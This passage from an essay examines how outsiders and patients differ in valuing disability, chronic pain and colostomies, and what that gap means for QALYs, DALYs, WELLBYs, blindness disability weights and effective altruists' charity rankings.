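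The same exercise had no detectable effect when people had to say what they would give up to avoid a condition. Damschroder and colleagues tried it on 1,117 people in the United States. Some answered a time trade-off and others a standard gamble, a question about what risk of death a person would accept for a chance of a cure. Those who had done the exercise gave much the same answers as those who had not (p = 0.20). The researchers suggest that thinking about adaptation changes how people expect a condition to feel but not how much they would give up to avoid it. The exercise could also backfire, as respondents who decided that a condition would become more upsetting over time gave it lower utilities than the others.

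However, the trade-offs people make between health and length of life can depend on how the poor health is described. In *Sick but satisfied*, respondents chose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. They were more willing to accept the poor health if the description included high satisfaction with life or with health. They may find it easier to believe what they are told about how satisfied they would be than to work it out themselves.

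### When outsiders are too optimistic

Outsiders seem to be too optimistic about chronic pain, although all of these explanations assume that they are too gloomy. Respondents in the adaptation study gave severe pain an average utility of 0.79, higher than paraplegia (0.73) or a colostomy (0.74). People with disabilities describe the opposite order, blaming a poor life more on pain and fatigue than on loss of function.

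In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) asked 2,656 people in the United States, some with chronic head or back pain, to each value life with either mild or severe chronic pain using a time trade-off. People with moderate or severe pain gave the severe case a lower utility than people with no pain did. People with severe pain also gave the mild case a lower utility than people with mild pain or none. Prospect theory doesn't easily explain the second result, since mild pain should look like a gain to someone whose own pain is severe.

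The researchers had predicted the reversal because pain has no clear outward sign. The same reasoning would apply to depression, but they tested only pain. Outsiders do know that pain is unpleasant. In *Sick but satisfied*, adding low satisfaction with health to a description of extreme pain made no significant difference to people's choices, perhaps because they had already assumed it. But outsiders may underestimate how far pain spoils everything else, as Pols and Limburg describe. If so, asking them to think about the rest of life would mislead them about pain, because the rest of life doesn't go on as before.

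Outsiders underestimate wellbeing for some conditions and overestimate it for others, so raising all their ratings by the same amount would not correct them. It would bring their ratings of paraplegia closer to what paraplegics report, but move their ratings of chronic pain further from what people in pain report. A uniform increase would not work even within lung disease, because the patients and the healthy people disagreed by 15 points about the mildest case and hardly at all about the most severe.

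## What the gap means for health and wellbeing metrics in effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find out which uses of money and time do the most good. Comparing cataract surgery with therapy for depression, for example, requires a common unit and a judgment of how bad each condition is on that unit. If outsiders make that judgment, their mistakes about disability can affect where the money goes.

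### Three units and who sets the numbers

A QALY is a year of life multiplied by its utility, so someone who lives ten years at a utility of 0.7 has 7 QALYs, and a treatment that kept her in full health for those years would add 3. Patients usually just describe their health on a questionnaire, and members of the public decide what each description is worth. In the UK, 3,395 members of the public answered time trade-off questions about states on the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. According to *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes*, most national guidelines require the public's valuations for reasons of democratic legitimacy, and the public's valuations are generally lower than patients' own.

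The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2008), in *QALYs versus Experience*, doubted that the public's answers measure what life with a condition is like. He argued that a sighted person who answers a trade-off question about blindness is reporting how much she fears it. He also noted that people's energy levels strongly affect how they rate their own wellbeing, but matter noticeably less in the public's valuations.

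The DALY measures health lost rather than health gained:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (people with the condition × disability weight × years)

If 1,000 people live for a year with a condition weighted at 0.2, they lose 200 DALYs. The standard weights come from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates the health lost to each disease and injury worldwide. Experts used to set these weights, but they now come from surveys of the general public (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*).

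*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) pooled surveys of about 61,000 people. Respondents read brief descriptions of two people with different conditions and said which of them was healthier. The more respondents agree, the further apart the two conditions' weights are. Answers to separate questions about programmes that save lives and programmes that improve health determine where the weights fall between 0 and 1. Salomon and colleagues intend the weights to measure loss of health, not loss of wellbeing, so a condition could deserve a high weight even if most people who have it are happy.

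The WELLBY leaves health out and counts life satisfaction:

WELLBYs = change in life satisfaction (0 to 10) × people × years

Therapy that raises ten women's life satisfaction from 4 to 5 out of 10 for two years produces 20 WELLBYs. The women rate their own lives, so nobody has to predict how they feel. But to compare therapy with saving lives, someone must decide which point on the scale is as bad as being dead. Ten extra years at 5 are worth 50 WELLBYs if that point is 0, but only 30 if it is 2.

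### The weight for blindness

In the 1990s, researchers asked health professionals how many blind people would have to live a year longer to match an extra year for 1,000 sighted people. An answer of 2,500 corresponds to a disability weight of 0.6. According to *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health*, the weight for blindness fell from 0.600 to 0.195 in the 2010 Global Burden of Disease study (GBD). The GBD has since lowered it to 0.187. Some effective altruists give the pre-2010 figure as 0.57.

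Much of the fall came from a change in the survey question. Respondents in earlier surveys judged who was more disabled, while those in the new ones judged who was less healthy. *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture "Vision for the World"* reports that many respondents thought blind people were perfectly healthy and just couldn't see. The World Health Organization later revised the weight to 0.338. The lower weight did not come from asking blind people about their lives, though it may please critics who think outsiders exaggerate how bad blindness is.

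The choice of disability weight can change the estimated size of a health problem even when people's health stays the same. *The economic impact of sight loss and blindness in the UK* put the burden of sight loss in 2013 at 219,106 DALYs with the 2004 weights and 81,033 with the 2010 weights. At the study's value of £88,825 per DALY, the cost falls from £19.5 billion to about £7.2 billion.

Small changes in the description of a health state also affect its disability weight. In the 2010 Global Burden of Disease study, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033. When Salomon and colleagues added the effects of social isolation to the description, the weight rose to 0.215. The weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after they added incontinence. The new descriptions are more complete, but respondents may also have overemphasized the added details because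 they had just read them.

A lower weight helps disabled people in one way and hurts them in another:

| Weight for blindness | DALYs averted by preventing ten years of blindness | Value of a year added to a blind person's life, if the weight applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.600 (before 2010) | 6.00 | 0.400 |
| 0.195 (GBD 2010) | 1.95 | 0.805 |
| 0.338 (World Health Organization) | 3.38 | 0.662 |

With the old weight of 0.57, these values would be 5.7 and 0.43. At any weight, the value of preventing a year of blindness and the value of adding a year to a blind person's life sum to 1, so a lower weight strengthens the case for saving blind people's lives and weakens the case for preventing or curing blindness.

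The GBD calculates years lost to death from age and life expectancy alone, so a blind woman who dies at 40 loses as many years as a sighted woman who dies at 40. Saving the blind woman's life is valued less only if an analyst evaluating a life-saving programme counts the extra years she lives as new years of disability.

### Colostomies and the two kinds of utility

Kahneman distinguishes two meanings of utility. Experience utility is a situation's value measured by how people feel while living in it. Decision utility is its value measured by what people would choose or sacrifice to gain or avoid it. WELLBYs come close to measuring experience utility, while most QALYs are based on decision utility. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, argue that neither is an adequate guide to policy by itself.

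Their best example is the colostomy. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 95 people who had a colostomy, 100 people who had since had theirs reversed, and 567 members of the public. According to Kahneman, the three groups reported much the same mood. But their time trade-offs, which Jeong and Cairns (2016) list in *Systematic review of health state utility values*, were far apart:

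| Group | Utility of life with a colostomy | Months given up out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 0.84 | 19 |
| Former patients | 0.64 | 43 |
| General public | 0.63 | 44 |

Current colostomy patients felt about as good as anyone else, but Loewenstein and Ubel report that they would give up a median of 18 months of life to be rid of the bag, which fits a utility of 0.84.

Former patients, who had lived both with a colostomy and without one, agreed with the public about how bad it is. Smith and colleagues suggest that these patients misremembered life with a colostomy and relied instead on a theory of how bad it must have been. So asking people who have been cured may not help if current patients have adapted and the public doesn't know what the condition is like.

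Kahneman has other evidence that people remember bad experiences poorly. He describes two men who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The first was in pain for 8 minutes and the second for 22, and the second spent more time at every level of pain. Yet the first man remembered the procedure as worse, because it ended when his pain was severe. People generally judge such episodes by their worst and final moments and largely ignore their length.

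Misremembering may not explain the whole difference. In *Happily Hopeless*, people with permanent colostomies became more satisfied with life over six months, while people who expected a reversal did not. Many former patients presumably knew their colostomy might be temporary, so their time with it may really have been worse than current patients' lives are now. Cured patients may therefore be poor judges of life with a permanent condition even if their memories are accurate.

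The case for measuring welfare by experience utility is that people often choose badly. They mispredict how they will feel, and their preferences depend on their starting point. If welfare means getting what one chooses, no choice can count as a mistake, whereas a measure of experience can show that a choice made someone worse off.

Loewenstein and Ubel's main objection is that such a measure would give very little weight to paraplegia or kidney failure, because people adapt to them emotionally. A government that relied on it might stop paying to prevent spinal injuries. The panel studies weaken this objection somewhat, since severe disability often lowered life satisfaction for years. But that loss is still much smaller than what many patients say they would sacrifice. Some dialysis patients, for example, would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

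Loewenstein and Ubel think such patients care about things other than mood. One is capability, the range of things a person is able to do. A man on dialysis may be cheerful and still mind that he can't travel for a month. Another is meaning, including how a life goes as a story. In a study of end-of-life care, the median respondent would give up 8.3 months of healthy life for a last month with less pain, more control over daily surroundings, a say in treatment and support for the family. If only the total amount of good mood mattered, no improvement in mood during a single month could be worth that much.

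But patients' trade-offs may also contain mistakes about mood. The dialysis patients who carried handheld computers expected to feel better without kidney disease than healthy people actually felt. If colostomy patients make the same error, some of the 18 months they would give up is for happiness that a cure would not bring. We can't tell from the trade-off how much of the sacrifice is for capability and how much is for this imagined happiness.

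Loewenstein and Ubel therefore propose informed deliberation. A random sample of the population would learn from experts how people with various conditions feel from moment to moment, take time to discuss the options, and then make recommendations. Participants would know what mood to expect with each condition, but could still decide that independence or knowledge matters more.

Information often fails to change people's choices. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an experiment with two operations for colon cancer, each of which cures 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20% die. With the second, 16% die and 4% survive with a complication such as a colostomy or a wound that takes a year to heal. More than 90% of people preferred each complication to death, yet most chose the first operation, and several attempts to correct this had little success. Reminding people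 that they would adapt also left their trade-offs unchanged. Either they had good reasons unrelated to mood, or they never fully took in what they were told, and it is hard to tell which.

### What effective altruists do with the metrics

Effective altruists have proposed new units that deal with the gap in different ways. Two of them modify the health-adjusted life year (HALY), a category that includes both QALYs and DALYs. The HALY+ would still use judgments about health, but from better-informed people, and could include some effects beyond health. It resembles Loewenstein and Ubel's deliberation. The subjective HALY (sHALY) would keep the descriptions of health but weight each state by the wellbeing of people who live in it. The disability weight for blindness would then come from blind people's own reports. If they have adapted well, that weight will be low, and preventing blindness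 will again look less worthwhile.

This trade-off comes up in effective altruists' online debates about disability. One commenter argued that no adjustment of the weights can satisfy every critic, since each change devalues either disabled people's lives or treatment for them. Another suggested subtracting a fixed number of years per disabled life, so that an extra year would be worth the same to everyone. Others replied that curing blindness in a one-year-old would then count no more than curing it in a 50-year-old. Under this proposal, the life of a deaf child who lived happily for a few months might even count as not worth living.

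Some participants think part of the problem is that DALYs are used for purposes they don't suit. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has expressed changes in animals' welfare in DALYs. But DALYs measure health, and locking a person in a cage might not add any, so they are an odd unit for the value of freeing hens from cages. Some disabled participants distrust any system that ranks conditions, while others say that living with pain convinced them to set priorities.

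GiveWell, which recommends charities by their cost-effectiveness, uses its own moral weights to put deaths averted, years of disability averted and extra income on one scale. The Happier Lives Institute compares charities in WELLBYs instead, and has recommended charities that treat depression with talking therapy.

The choice of unit can change which of two programmes ranks higher. In the UK's EQ-5D values, having some problems with walking, washing and usual activities gives a utility of 0.71, while moderate anxiety or depression alone gives 0.848. If preventing a year of either costs the same, preventing the physical problems gains nearly twice as many QALYs (0.29 against 0.15).

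The comparison in WELLBYs depends on how much each condition lowers life satisfaction. Oswald and Powdthavee found that severe disability still lowered it by about 0.4 points after three years on a scale from 1 to 7, or roughly 0.67 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Therapy that raised a depressed person's life satisfaction by one point for a year would therefore do more good than preventing a year of established severe disability. On these figures, the depression programme ranks first in WELLBYs, although it ranks second in QALYs.

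That doesn't prove that the WELLBY ranking is right. Low life satisfaction is almost a symptom of depression, so a unit based on life satisfaction is bound to register depression strongly, but it may miss capabilities that a disabled person has lost and would pay to regain. WELLBYs would probably also raise the priority of chronic pain, because outsiders seem to underestimate how bad it is, so they don't always favour mental health over physical health.

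### Whether QALYs discriminate against disabled people

Suppose a hospital can extend the life of only one of two patients by ten years, and one will be blind while the other will be in full health. Counting QALYs favours the sighted patient. Ben Davies, in *Bursting Bubbles?*, sets out several objections. If outsiders overestimate how bad blindness is, the calculation builds their prejudice into the decision. Even if blindness makes life worse, the blind patient has already suffered that disadvantage, and losing the treatment because of it would add a second. Critics call this double jeopardy. Someone who has adapted may also value another year of life as much as anyone else. In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurer for older and some disabled people, from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

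Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, two philosophers in the effective altruism movement, reply that avoiding this discrimination leads to inconsistent choices. In their example, a health service can either give Alice 45 more years, blind, or treat Beth. Beth could have 60 more years, blind, or 35 in full health, and she prefers the 35. If the service ignores disability, it should choose Alice's 45 years over Beth's 35, and Beth's 60 years over Alice's 45. But if it treats Beth, it should give her the 35 years she prefers, so for every option there is another it should choose instead. Beckstead and Ord would rather accept some discrimination than this inconsistency.

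Davies answers that counting disability doesn't prevent the circle. Suppose blindness has a utility of 0.4. Chris could live 60 more years blind (24 QALYs). Don could live 55 more years blind (22 QALYs) or 35 in full health (35 QALYs). By QALYs, Don's 35 healthy years rank above Chris's 60 blind years, which rank above Don's 55. But Don, unlike Beth, prefers the longer life, and if the service respects that, its ranking is circular too.

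Beckstead and Ord could defend overruling Don on the grounds that 35 healthy years would do him more good. Davies replies that patients' preferences would then count only when they matched the official measure, which hardly respects their autonomy. His answer seems right. Any fixed measure of benefit can conflict with patients' reasonable preferences, so this conflict gives no special reason to discount disabled people's lives.

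A health service could instead count every year of life saved as 1, whoever lives it, and use disability weights only for improvements in health. But saving a blind woman's life and also restoring her sight would then score 1.195 a year with the 2010 weight for blindness, which is odd because a year of full health scores only 1.
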